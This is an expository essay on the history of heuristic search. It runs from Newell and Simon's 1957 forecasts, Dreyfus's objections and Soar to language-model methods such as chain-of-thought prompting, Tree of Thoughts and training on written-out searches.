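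## From puzzles to a general theory of intelligence, 1958 to 2012

Simon was already making claims about intelligence in general in 1957, when he and Newell had little to show besides the Logic Theorist. On 14 November that year he gave a banquet talk in Pittsburgh to operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like production schedules. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published it as joint work. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes much of the talk. Simon told his audience that their methods worked only on well-structured problems, which have a numerical goal and a known way to calculate the answer. Most of an executive's problems are not like that. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, is looking for words rather than numbers. Simon argued that heuristic programs would open up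 these problems too, and that computers would eventually handle the whole range of problems that people do. He also made four forecasts for the next ten years:

1. A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
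4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

Mathematicians as well as psychologists objected. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote the mathematician Richard Bellman, who thought it irresponsible to talk of machines that think, learn and create without carefully defining those words.

### Dreyfus's objections

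The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a more thorough attack. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired him as a consultant, through his brother Stuart, to evaluate Newell and Simon's work. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, checked the forecasts against the progress so far and compared the researchers to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress toward the moon. A computer's geometry proof that one admirer had hailed as new went back to Pappus, around AD 300, and showed that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves. Dreyfus found that machine translation had also stagnated after quick success on easy tasks, and that work on pattern recognition had started late and stalled early.

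Dreyfus thought that people avoid large searches by doing things that no digital computer could do. A chess player in one of Newell and Simon's protocols notices that an enemy rook is undefended before working through particular moves. Dreyfus argued that the player found the rook without checking every piece, because information from the whole board, on the fringe of the player's awareness, had made that area look promising.

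Dreyfus also pointed out that people can tell what matters in a problem. GPS could plan only because Newell, Shaw and Simon had sorted the rules of logic into essential and inessential ones before the program ran. Dreyfus thought this sorting was the insight that needed explaining. He argued that a program to do the sorting would need another program to determine what was essential, and so on forever.

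Dreyfus took his example from language from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. When a story about a child's lost toy box includes the sentence "The box was in the pen", readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because they know how big boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel thought nobody could give a computer all the facts needed for such cases, and Dreyfus added that it could never search them all in time.

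Dreyfus's point about planning is strong. Ernst's work on GPS later supported it, since the program could solve the Tower of Hanoi only if a person ranked the disks in the right order. But it did not follow that progress would need a different sort of computer, as Dreyfus concluded. Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* reprints a reply by Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, who accused him of treating his own failure to imagine a method as evidence that none existed. Language models now run on digital computers and have no trouble with the box in the pen. But they learned to handle it from text, not from hand-written heuristics, so Dreyfus was right to doubt Simon's method.

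### How the forecasts turned out

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about thirty years later than Newell and Simon had forecast. It examined some 200 million positions a second. In 1976, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon thought that brute-force search had become a much less promising route to good chess, and noted that grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches. Their forecast came true through a method that does little to explain how people play.

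The theorem also took much longer than ten years. A plausible first case is the Robbins conjecture in algebra, which dates from the 1930s and was proved in 1996 by a program William McCune wrote. By 2026 AI systems were settling famous open problems in mathematics.

The forecast about music is hard to judge because nobody had agreed which critics would decide. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program for Bach, but this was a test of imitation, and the listeners were not a panel of critics.

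Whether the psychology forecast came true depends on its last clause, which also allowed theories to be qualitative statements about programs. Few psychologists wrote their theories as programs, but many came to describe the mind as storing, retrieving and processing information. Those descriptions might count, but only on a reading so loose that the forecast could hardly fail.

In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. He was right about the direction, but the ten-year limit made the forecasts bold, and at least two of them missed it by decades.

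### Symbols and search

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus turned his objections into a list of assumptions behind AI research. *Existential phenomenology and cognitive science* summarizes one of them as the unjustified belief that the mind works like a digital computer, by manipulating symbols. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon defended a belief of this kind, proposing it as a scientific hypothesis that evidence could support or refute.

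Newell and Simon defined a symbol as a physical pattern, such as a mark on paper or a setting of switches. Symbols combine into expressions, and a physical symbol system is a machine that contains expressions and processes for creating, copying, changing and destroying them. An expression *designates* a thing if, given the expression, the system can affect that thing or behave in ways that depend on it. If an expression designates a process, the system can *interpret* the expression by carrying out the process. In GPS, one expression might stand for a logical formula, and another for the rule that changes "A implies B" into "not-A or B", which the program could apply. General-purpose computers fit the definition, and Newell and Simon thought people did too.

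In the physical symbol system hypothesis, Newell and Simon proposed that such a system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. They defined general intelligent action as behavior that serves the system's goals and adapts to circumstances, with about the same scope as human action.

The "sufficient" half of the physical symbol system hypothesis means that any symbol system of sufficient size can, with the right organization, show general intelligence. Newell and Simon's evidence was twenty years of programs that played games, proved theorems and interpreted speech. No failed program could refute the claim, because its defenders could always blame the program's organization. Language models support the claim, at least if it is read literally, since they run on general-purpose computers, which are symbol systems.

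The "necessary" half means that anything with general intelligence will prove on analysis to be a symbol system, so a single counterexample would refute it. Newell and Simon's evidence was that programs had successfully modeled human thinking in several areas and that no rival theory was equally specific. Neither is strong evidence. As with the Logic Theorist, a program can match what people do without working the way they work, and someone could still produce an equally specific rival theory.

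Their second proposal, the heuristic search hypothesis, is that symbol systems solve problems by generating expressions and progressively modifying them until one is a solution. On this view, a solver with a problem has a test for solutions and a way to generate candidates. Newell and Simon used the idea to answer a puzzle in Plato's *Meno* about how anyone can look for what they don't know, or recognize it when they find it. Chess players, for example, can recognize checkmate without being able to produce a strategy that guarantees it.

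Symbol systems have to search because their resources are limited, but a system that searches more isn't more intelligent. Someone solving 3x + 4 = x + 10 could try one number after another. A better solver compares the equation with the form of the answer, "x = a number", and removes the differences:

1. Subtract x from both sides: 2x + 4 = 10.
2. Subtract 4: 2x = 6.
3. Divide by 2: x = 3.

Newell and Simon counted even a calculation with no wrong turns as search, in a tree with only one branch at each step, though they admitted that the example might seem unusual. This stretches the word "search". If such a calculation qualifies, it is hard to imagine any problem solving that would count against their hypothesis.

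### The challenge from neural networks

Neural networks provided the rival theory that had been missing. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe two schools of research. One modeled intelligence as problem solving and used logic, and the other modeled it as learning and used statistics. The second school, which included neural network research, became prominent again in the mid-1980s. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network on pairs of English verbs and their past tenses. It learned both regular and irregular verbs, and went through a stage of wrongly adding "-ed" to irregular ones, as children do. Yet it contained no rule about adding "-ed", only connection strengths across the network. A computer that simulates such a network is a symbol system, but its symbols stand for connection strengths, not for verbs or rules. If human thinking works like the network, it does not consist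 of the symbol manipulation that Newell and Simon described.

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn gave the best-known reply in 1988. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". A symbol system explains this easily, because both sentences contain the same parts in a different order, while a network could learn one and not the other. They argued that a network guaranteed to handle both would merely be a symbol system built out of neurons. The argument identified a real weakness in the networks of the time. But its last step makes the claim that intelligence requires a symbol system almost impossible to refute, because any network that succeeded would be counted as a symbol system.

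### Newell's complaint about psychology

Newell worried instead that psychologists' experiments did not add up to a theory. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, Newell (1972) commented on symposium papers that he admired. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had discovered and 24 either-or questions they were trying to settle, such as whether the mind processes things serially or in parallel. Each new phenomenon led to many experiments, but the questions only became less clear. He expected another thirty years to add about a hundred phenomena and forty questions, and doubted that psychology would be much closer to explaining people.

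He blamed this partly on experimenters who did not know what method their subjects were using, or who averaged over several methods. If each learner jumps suddenly from ignorance to mastery, but at a different moment, the group's average rises smoothly, and the experimenter sees gradual learning even though no individual learned gradually.

Newell suggested three remedies. Psychologists could write complete models that performed the experimental task, study every aspect of one complex task, such as chess, or build a single program that performed many different tasks. He ended by wondering what psychology would look like in 1992, when he expected to retire. He died in 1992, and according to Simon he had spent his last decade on the third remedy.

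### Soar

Newell built this program, Soar, with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, and made it the centerpiece of his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*. Soar is a *cognitive architecture*, meaning the fixed machinery of memory, decision and learning that stays the same from task to task. It treats every task as a search through a problem space and stores its long-term knowledge as condition-action rules. It works in a cycle:

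1. All the rules whose conditions match the working memory fire together. Some propose operators, and others rank the proposals.
2. If the rankings single out one operator, Soar applies it and starts the cycle again.
3. If they don't, Soar has reached an *impasse*. It automatically creates a subgoal to resolve the impasse, and searches for a way to do so in another problem space.
4. When the subgoal produces a result, Soar stores it as a new rule. The conditions of the rule are the features of the original situation that the result depended on.

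Suppose Soar has to solve the Game of 24 with 4, 9, 10 and 13, and knows only the rules of arithmetic. Its rules propose 36 first moves but give it no basis for choosing among them, so it reaches an impasse and creates a subgoal, in which it tries out moves on a copy of the state. Subtracting 4 from 10 leaves 6, 9 and 13, which leads to another impasse and subgoal. Eventually Soar finds that 13 − 9 gives 4, and 6 × 4 gives 24. It stores a rule to prefer 13 − 9 when 6, 9 and 13 are left, and another to prefer 10 − 4 at the start. Next time, it solves the puzzle without searching. The first rule also helps with 2, 3, 9 and 13, because 2 × 3 leaves 6, 9 and 13.

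Soar's designers called this learning *chunking*. It gave the theory a way for solvers to improve as they work, which Newell and Simon had left out in 1972. It also offered a mechanism for the change from search to recognition that psychologists had seen in experts. GPS had three fixed types of subgoal, but Soar creates a subgoal whenever it lacks the knowledge to continue. This includes cases where it has chosen an operator but can't yet apply it, which was one of the GPS types. Its designers ran it on puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi and on part of the job of configuring computers for customers, which had required a large specialized program.

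But a person still had to write the rules that proposed Soar's first operators. Soar could set up further spaces to resolve its impasses, but it did not explain how someone reads a new puzzle and decides what the states and operators are. It could also use almost any strategy its rules described, so the architecture alone did not predict which one a person would use.

### Why the research stalled

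Ohlsson dates the decline of research on problem solving to the late 1980s and early 1990s, when Newell was presenting Soar. He thinks cognitive architectures contributed to it. Their basic steps take between about 50 milliseconds and a few tenths of a second, so researchers tested them with tasks that subjects already knew how to do and that lasted a few seconds at most. At that scale, Ohlsson writes, problem solving becomes invisible, "like an elephant viewed from one inch away". Architectures explain what all thinking has in common, so they don't explain what is particular to solving unfamiliar problems.

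The older method had also reached a dead end, because it could explain how one person solved one problem, but nobody knew how to combine such explanations. Ohlsson had studied puzzles that describe a stack of colored blocks and ask which block is directly below another. Some people imagined the whole stack and read off the answer, while others eliminated the possible answers one by one, and these two strategies can't be averaged. In 1980 he tried writing a grammar that would generate all the strategies for this kind of puzzle, but couldn't draw any general conclusion about problem solving from it. One protocol could also take 10 to 30 hours to analyze, and Ohlsson once needed 46 pages to report four minutes of someone's thinking, so supervisors steered their students away from the method.

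The search for a strategy that people use on every problem had also failed. In the 1970s James Greeno found that people solved a river-crossing puzzle in short runs of forward moves, without the stack of subgoals that the General Problem Solver (GPS) used.

None of this refuted heuristic search, and Ohlsson doubts that anything could. Anyone who faces an unfamiliar problem has to try things, judge the results and change course when they are bad, so he considers search a necessary part of any system that solves such problems. Newell and Simon had presented it in 1976 as an empirical finding. If Ohlsson is right, then seeing people search is not much of a discovery, and the facts worth finding out are which spaces they search and how they choose their steps. He divides this into five questions:

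- How do people perceive a problem, and what lets them see it differently after they get stuck?
- How do they pick out a few relevant actions from the hundreds or thousands they know? People often think only of an object's usual use.
- Where does the main goal come from? In a laboratory the experimenter supplies it. Among astronomers, some tried to reconcile their observations with circular orbits, while others asked what shape the orbits really were.
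- Why do people have preferences on a problem they have never seen? Asked to connect a square of nine dots with four straight lines, without lifting the pen, they draw almost all their lines inside the square, and few of them diagonally.
- How do they judge whether a step has helped? Counting the people on the far bank is a sensible measure in the river puzzle, but at the hardest crossing it points the wrong way.

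Ohlsson concedes that general theories of perception, memory and judgment might answer all five questions, which would leave no separate theory of problem solving to find. He doubts they will, because each question involves behavior that researchers in those fields have had little reason to study. For example, researchers on problem solving discovered that people tend to think only of an object's usual use.

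## Prompting language models to search, 2022 to 2026

Researchers returned to heuristic search because language models often failed at problems that take several steps. They looked for remedies that required no further training, only changes to the *prompt*, the text that a model receives and continues.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, began the prompt with eight worked examples. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, and the answer explains that 2 cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then tends to write out the steps for the next question too. Asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 and bought 6, one model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers and 9, the correct number, when they included the steps. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the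 method more than doubled the share of problems that the largest models solved, but it did not help small models.

Wei and colleagues also tested why prompting a model to write out its steps worked. Performance barely improved when they asked the model to write a row of dots before answering, or to put the steps after the answer. The model apparently has to write the steps first so that it can use them in its answer.

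*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) added subgoals. The model first breaks a problem into easier ones, then solves them in order, with the earlier answers in the prompt. One task was to join the last letters of a list of words. For "think, machine, learning", the model first solves "think, machine", which gives "ke", and then adds the "g" from "learning". The examples in the prompt had at most three words. On lists of twelve words, the method got 74% right, compared with 32% for chain-of-thought prompting.

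GPS created a subgoal when something prevented it from applying an operator. In least-to-most prompting, the model copies a way of dividing the problem from examples that people wrote, then works through the parts in a fixed order. When joining the last letters of a list of words, it sometimes dropped a letter partway through and carried the mistake to the end. Zhou and colleagues borrowed the method's name from educational psychology, where it describes a way of teaching students a new skill.

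### Tree of Thoughts

In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) cite Newell, Shaw and Simon's 1959 report on GPS and Newell and Simon's 1972 book. They take from these works the idea of problem solving as a search through a tree, with partial solutions as nodes and operators as branches. They wanted a model to be able to look ahead and backtrack, which an ordinary chain of thought does not do.

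Their method combines a language model with an ordinary program. The program stores the tree, decides which part to extend, and calls the model to suggest and judge steps. Applying the method to a new kind of problem requires four choices.

A thought is a piece of text that serves as one step. It must be small enough for the model to produce several good alternatives, and large enough for the model to judge whether it helps. A single token is usually too small to judge, and a whole book is too large to write well in one step. In the Game of 24, a thought is one calculation and the numbers left after it, such as "13 − 9 = 4 (left: 4 4 10)". In a crossword, it is a word for one clue, and in a short piece of writing, it is a plan.

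**How the model proposes thoughts.** When there are very many possible thoughts, as with plans, the program sends the same prompt several times and gets different replies because of the randomness in the model's output. When there are few, repeating the prompt would produce many duplicates, so the program asks for a list of different thoughts in one reply.

**How the model rates partial solutions.** In the Game of 24, the program prompts the model to judge whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, with "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" as the possible ratings. The model may try a few calculations, or rule out 1, 2 and 3 as too small. The program collects three ratings for each state. For writing, where a score is hard to justify, the model compares five plans and votes several times for the best one.

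In breadth-first search, the program extends several states at once and keeps the best results. In depth-first search, it follows the most promising line until it succeeds or its rating drops too low, then returns to the previous state and tries the next candidate.

```
BREADTH-FIRST, keeping b states
    kept = the starting state
    for each step of the solution:
        candidates = all the steps the model proposes from the kept states
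        score every candidate from the model's ratings
        kept = the b candidates with the highest scores
    have the model write the answer from the best kept state

DEPTH-FIRST from state s
    if s is complete, record the answer
    otherwise, for each step the model proposes from s, best first:
        if the rating of the new state is above a threshold:
            DEPTH-FIRST from the new state
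```

### One puzzle, step by step

Yao and colleagues also use 4, 9, 10 and 13 as an example. The ratings below are invented to show how a breadth-first search that keeps five states could solve the puzzle. "Sure" scores 2 points, "maybe" 1 and "impossible" 0.

| Proposed first step | Numbers left | Can they make 24? | Three ratings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes | sure, sure, sure | 6 |
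| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes | sure, maybe, sure | 5 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No | sure, maybe, maybe | 4 |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | Yes | maybe, maybe, maybe | 3 |
| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5, 10, 13 | No | maybe, maybe, maybe | 3 |
| 10 + 13 = 23 | 4, 9, 23 | No | impossible, maybe, impossible | 1 |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | No | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0 |

The program keeps the top five states, including two dead ends, and prompts the model for next steps from each. From 4, 4, 10 the model proposes 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6. Two other states lead to the same pair: 6, 9, 13 through 13 − 9 = 4, and 3, 4, 9 through 9 − 3 = 6. The model rates 4 and 6 as "sure", and the program keeps them. The third step is 4 × 6 = 24, and the model then writes the whole formula.

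The example shows why it helps to keep several states. If the model had rated 10, 13, 13 a little higher and 4, 4, 10 a little lower, a program that kept only one state would have chosen a dead end. The example also shows some waste. Three of the five places in the second round hold the same pair of numbers, because the program stores the steps that led to each and so treats them as different.

This version of Tree of Thoughts never backtracks, because the program can't recover a state it has dropped. People are unlikely to search this way because their short-term memory is small. The depth-first version is closer to what people do when they reach a dead end.

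### Results and costs in 2023

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, in May 2023 on 100 fairly hard Game of 24 puzzles.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 7.3% | |
| One chain of thought | 4% | |
| Most common answer from 100 chains of thought | 9% | |
| At least one correct answer among 100 chains | 49% | $0.47 |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one state | 45% | |
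| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five states | 74% | $0.74 |

About 60% of the chains of thought had already failed after the first step, often within three words such as "4 + 9".

The fairest comparison is with 100 separate chains, which cost somewhat less but generated slightly more text. That method has an advantage because a puzzle counts as solved if any of the 100 answers is right, even if the model cannot identify it. The search still solved many more puzzles.

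These numbers are now out of date, since they come from one model in 2023. Yao and colleagues also found that the method helped little where a chain of thought already worked well, raising GPT-4's score on 100 GSM8K problems only from 86% to 90%.

Crosswords were a better test of backtracking. On 20 small puzzles of five words across and five down, the depth-first version got 60% of the words right and completed four puzzles, while chain-of-thought prompting got under 16% of the words right. When Yao and colleagues removed backtracking, so that the program kept filling in the most promising word and overwrote earlier words if necessary but never returned to an earlier state, it got 20% of the words right.

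### What changed since the General Problem Solver

Tree of Thoughts and GPS divide the work between person and machine differently:

| | General Problem Solver | Tree of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Problem space | A person defines the objects, operators and differences | A person decides what counts as a step and writes the prompts |
| Operators | A person writes them, and the program applies them exactly | The model proposes each step and works out its result, sometimes wrongly |
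| Heuristic | A person ranks the differences and lists the operators that reduce each one | The model rates the states |
| Subgoals | The program creates them when an operator does not fit | None |
| Memory | The program stores the goals | A separate program stores the tree, and the model sees only what that program puts in each prompt |
| Test for success | The program compares the result with the goal | An arithmetic check in the Game of 24, the model's own judgment in writing |

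Tree of Thoughts and GPS differ most in how they choose a step. GPS starts from a difference between the current state and the goal and looks for a step that reduces it, whereas in Tree of Thoughts the model proposes steps first and rates the results afterward. Yao and colleagues therefore adopted heuristic search but not means-ends analysis, although they cite the report that introduced GPS.

A language model learns enough in training to rate a state without the ranked list of differences that Ernst had to write for each task, so the method also works where nobody could write one. Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4 for four-paragraph passages in which each paragraph had to end with a given sentence, unrelated to the other three. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, some of the researchers preferred the Tree of Thoughts passage in 41 cases and the chain-of-thought passage in 21. The disadvantage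 is that no one can see directly why a language model called a state "sure", whereas Newell and Simon could say why GPS rejected a step.

Tree of Thoughts partly answers Dreyfus's objection to planning in GPS, since the language model itself picks out what matters in a state. But people still choose the problem space. Yao and colleagues decided that a Game of 24 solution has three steps of one calculation each, and that a new word in a crossword must not change letters already filled in.

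Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reason from Future*, came closer to the older programs by working backward from the goal. With 1, 2, 12 and 12, for example, the model first proposes a last calculation, such as 12 + 12 = 24, and then looks for a step that leads toward two 12s. That makes it less likely to try unhelpful steps such as 2 + 12 = 14. GPT-4 solved 95% of the puzzles this way and visited about 9 states on average, compared with 74% and 61 states for Tree of Thoughts. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, solved 89% with about 10 states. The Logic Theorist also worked backward, from the theorem it had to prove, but Xu and colleagues say they took the idea from solving a maze by starting at its exit.

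### Can a model judge its own partial solutions?

Tree of Thoughts depends on the model's ratings, and some researchers doubt that models can judge their own work. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) had GPT-4 propose an answer, judge it in a separate prompt, and try again using the criticism, for up to 15 rounds. They tested it on the Game of 24, on coloring the points of a network so that no two connected points match, and on planning problems such as rearranging blocks. Self-criticism made GPT-4's results worse in nearly every case, because it often rejected correct answers.

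Replacing the judge with a program that always checked answers correctly improved the results substantially, and how much the program explained made little difference. Even repeating the same question to GPT-4 until the program accepted an answer kept most of the gain. Stechly and colleagues suggest that the model approximately recalls text it has seen, so checking an answer may not be easier for it than finding one. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) uses the same results to argue that models cannot improve their plans by criticizing them.

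One reply is that judging is easier in Tree of Thoughts. Stechly and colleagues tested verdicts on complete answers, where a single wrong rejection throws away a solution. Ratings only have to rank good states above bad ones often enough, and Yao and colleagues wrote that they "only need to be approximately helpful". Yao and colleagues also tried replacing GPT-4 with the older GPT-3.5 in each role. The success rate fell from 74% to 64% when GPT-3.5 rated the steps GPT-4 proposed, and to 31% when GPT-4 rated the steps GPT-3.5 proposed, so for this puzzle the quality of the proposals mattered more than the quality of the ratings.

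The crossword results are less reassuring. GPT-4 took "agend", an old word, for a misspelling of "agenda", and the program abandoned lines of search that contained it. When Yao and colleagues stopped the program from abandoning lines that the model rated impossible, it found the complete solution to four puzzles, including three it had missed before, but got fewer words right overall. The ratings were therefore useful on average but sometimes ruled out the correct answer.

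In *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026) worked out mathematically how much the quality of the ratings matters. They treat the model as a random process that moves from one partial solution to the next, and let a program restart it from any partial solution it has already reached. Suppose a solution takes 10 steps and the model has a 50% chance at each step of going irretrievably wrong. One uninterrupted attempt has a 1 in 1,024 chance of succeeding. A program that retries each step until it succeeds needs about 20 steps on average.

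They proved that the best program needs very little memory if it knows exactly how many more steps it will take, on average, to finish from each state. It keeps one state, has the model generate a next state from it, and moves on only if the new state is better. The search therefore follows a single path with short dead ends. Keeping several states, as Tree of Thoughts does, is a way to cope with unreliable ratings.

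Azarmehr and colleagues also studied two kinds of unreliable rating. If the errors are random and independent, the program can ask again and still find the solution reasonably efficiently. If an adversary chooses the errors, no program can guarantee finding it reasonably efficiently, even when every rating is close to the true value. Much of the dispute over self-judgment is therefore about whether a model's mistakes are random or systematic. Asking three times, as Yao and colleagues did, corrects an occasional slip but doesn't help if the model reliably mistakes "agend" for a misspelling.

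In their own test on the Game of 24, a version of this method adapted to imperfect ratings solved 81% of the puzzles and used about 20% less text than Tree of Thoughts. The 81% comes from the better of two runs, so the improvement over Tree of Thoughts' 74% may be partly luck.

Stechly and colleagues recommend using a separate program as the judge, which avoids the problem but is possible only for some tasks. In the Game of 24, a program that could rate every state perfectly could also solve the puzzle, making the model unnecessary. Models are most useful as judges for tasks where no such program exists, such as writing. Stechly and colleagues left those tasks out because they have no agreed standard of correctness, so their results don't settle how well models judge them.

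### The method as classical heuristic search

Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, describes Tree of Thoughts in the standard terms of research on search algorithms, which computer scientists have studied since the 1960s. Proposing thoughts corresponds to generating the states that can follow a given state, except that the model produces only some of them, and different ones each time. The ratings correspond to an unusual kind of heuristic.

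The standard search algorithm A* (pronounced "A star") scores each state by adding the length of the path to it and an estimate of the length that remains. A state reached in 3 moves, with an estimated 4 to go, has a total of 7. A* always continues from the state with the lowest total, and if the estimate is never too high, the first solution it finds is the shortest. Most Tree of Thoughts systems instead estimate how likely a state is to lead to success. A probability can't meaningfully be added to a number of moves, and even after a conversion nothing ensures that the estimate is never too high, so the first solution is no longer guaranteed to be the shortest.

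Sharon compared the designs in nine papers and found that none calculated its heuristic from an explicit description of the problem. The systems checked finished answers exactly but used a trained model to estimate the value of unfinished ones. GPS was closer to classical search in this respect, because it calculated differences directly from the expressions. Sharon also found that systems for problems with short solutions, like the Game of 24, usually compare many states side by side, while those for longer problems follow one line to its end before comparing it with others.

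Sharon leaves open how to recognize that two different series of thoughts lead to the same situation, as with the three ways of reaching 4 and 6. In the Game of 24 a program could compare the numbers left, but comparing states described in ordinary prose is much harder. Hamm and Ajanovic (2026), in *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, suggest asking the model whether a state is new compared with earlier ones, and dropping the state if it is not.

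Hamm and Ajanovic took the idea of filtering states by novelty from planning programs, which measure novelty exactly. These programs describe each state as a list of facts and keep it only if it contains a small enough combination of facts that has not appeared before. Hamm and Ajanovic calculated that in the Game of 24, where the full tree for a puzzle averages 3,698 states, the exact test could remove 88% of them. A language model may do less well because it has to estimate novelty from the wording of its prompt and what it learned in training.

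### Language models as production systems

Sumers, Yao and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on Tree of Thoughts, drew on a different part of the old theory, production systems, in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023). They point out that production systems began in the 1940s as rules for rewriting strings of symbols, before Newell used them to describe people's strategies. A language model also changes strings. When it continues a prompt X with Y, this can be written as the production X → X Y. Because the model gives each possible continuation a probability, they call it a probabilistic production system.

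A set of productions also needs a way to choose which one fires next, which in Soar is the decision cycle. Sumers and colleagues argue that prompting does a similar job for language models. Adding worked examples to a question makes some continuations more likely, and asking the model to criticize its answer and then answer again sets up a fixed series of productions.

They then describe a general design for *language agents*, programs that use a language model to decide what to do. An agent has a working memory for its current situation and goals, and may have long-term memories for past events, facts and procedures. It repeatedly proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out, much as Soar does. Tree of Thoughts fits this design as an agent that has no long-term memory and whose only outside action is to submit an answer. The design is useful for comparing systems, and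 it removes the need to write thousands of rules by hand, which limited Soar.

However, the analogy is a weak account of how a model solves a problem. The rules that Newell inferred for S3 were informative because each had its own condition, which a reader could check against the protocol. The production X → X Y applies to any text. Only the probabilities distinguish one step from another, and they come from billions of numbers that nobody can read as rules. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that this opacity is the main disadvantage of language models compared with traditional production systems.

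### Using the theory and citing it

Papers that cite Newell and Simon differ in how much of the theory they use. Tree of Thoughts implements part of it, with states, operators, a heuristic and a search. Removing one of these changes the results, as the crossword test without backtracking shows. Yao and colleagues measured how many problems the model solved but did not compare its steps with think-aloud protocols from people, so they were not using the theory to explain human problem solving. Sumers and colleagues use it as an analogy and a source of designs.

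Other papers use the ideas without citing Newell and Simon. Sharon discusses states, operators and heuristics throughout but cites nothing by either of them, probably because search algorithms have long been a subject of their own in computer science.

A paper can also cite early AI research without using it. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025), a position paper on how people and AI agents might solve problems together, summarizes the design by Sumers and colleagues and remarks that production systems played a crucial role in early symbolic AI, but nothing else in the summary depends on that remark.

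## Search within the written reasoning of trained models, 2024 to 2026

In Tree of Thoughts, a separate program stores the tree and runs the search. This takes many calls to the model, and the model learns nothing from the searches. From 2024 researchers also tried training models to write out the whole search themselves, including wrong turns. The model's text then replaces the stored tree, because the model can go back to any state it has written down.

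### Training on searches that contain mistakes

Most text used to train models contains the result of someone's thinking and leaves out the false starts. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) suspected that this was why models rarely recovered from a mistake. They tested the idea on Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target varies, using puzzles with four numbers and a target between 10 and 100.

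The examples came from ordinary search programs, with each run turned into text. The programs used twelve strategies, some breadth-first and some depth-first, and two simple heuristics. One heuristic favored states whose numbers had a sum close to the target, and the other favored those with a sum close to one of the target's factors.

One of their puzzles asks for 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. The shortest solution takes three steps: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80, and 98 − 80 = 18. A written-out breadth-first search for the same puzzle starts like this, in simplified notation:

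```
Numbers 74, 24, 36, 44. Target 18.
  try 74 - 44 = 30, leaving 24, 36, 30     (state A)
  try 44 - 36 = 8,  leaving 74, 24, 8      (state B)
  try 44 - 24 = 20, leaving 74, 36, 20     (state C)
  try 74 - 24 = 50, leaving 36, 44, 50     (state D)
  try 74 - 36 = 38, leaving 24, 44, 38     (state E)
Move to state A
  try 36 - 24 = 12, leaving 30, 12
  try 36 - 30 = 6,  leaving 24, 6
  ...
Move to state E
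  ...
```

The search goes to state A first because its numbers add up to 90, which is closer to 18 than the other four sums. It soon reaches 24 and 6, which are one subtraction away from 18, but it works through states E, B, C and D before it returns to them. The text records the states, the steps and the moves back but not the heuristic's scores, so a model that learns from it has to learn for itself which states are promising.

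Gandhi and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 of these texts, of which only 57% reached the target. They trained a second model on the shortest solutions to the same puzzles. On new sets of numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51% of the puzzles, while the model trained only on clean solutions solved 26%, although it had seen nearly twice as many correct answers. The search programs did slightly better on average than either model, but they didn't have to do the arithmetic in words. The model trained on searches did, and it made about two arithmetic errors per search.

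They then had the model attempt puzzles, trained it on the attempts that reached the target, and repeated the process. This added about 5 percentage points, and a form of reinforcement learning that rewarded short, correct searches added about 6. The improved models solved 36% of a set of training puzzles on which the original search had failed. They also solved about 4% of the puzzles that none of the twelve strategies had solved, which is better evidence that they had learned something the programs did not contain. Their searches shifted toward states that the factor heuristic favors, and people also commonly look for factors in the Game of 24.

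The method needs a program that can already search the problem, and a written search can be very long. A search with five numbers instead of four could run to 60,000 tokens.

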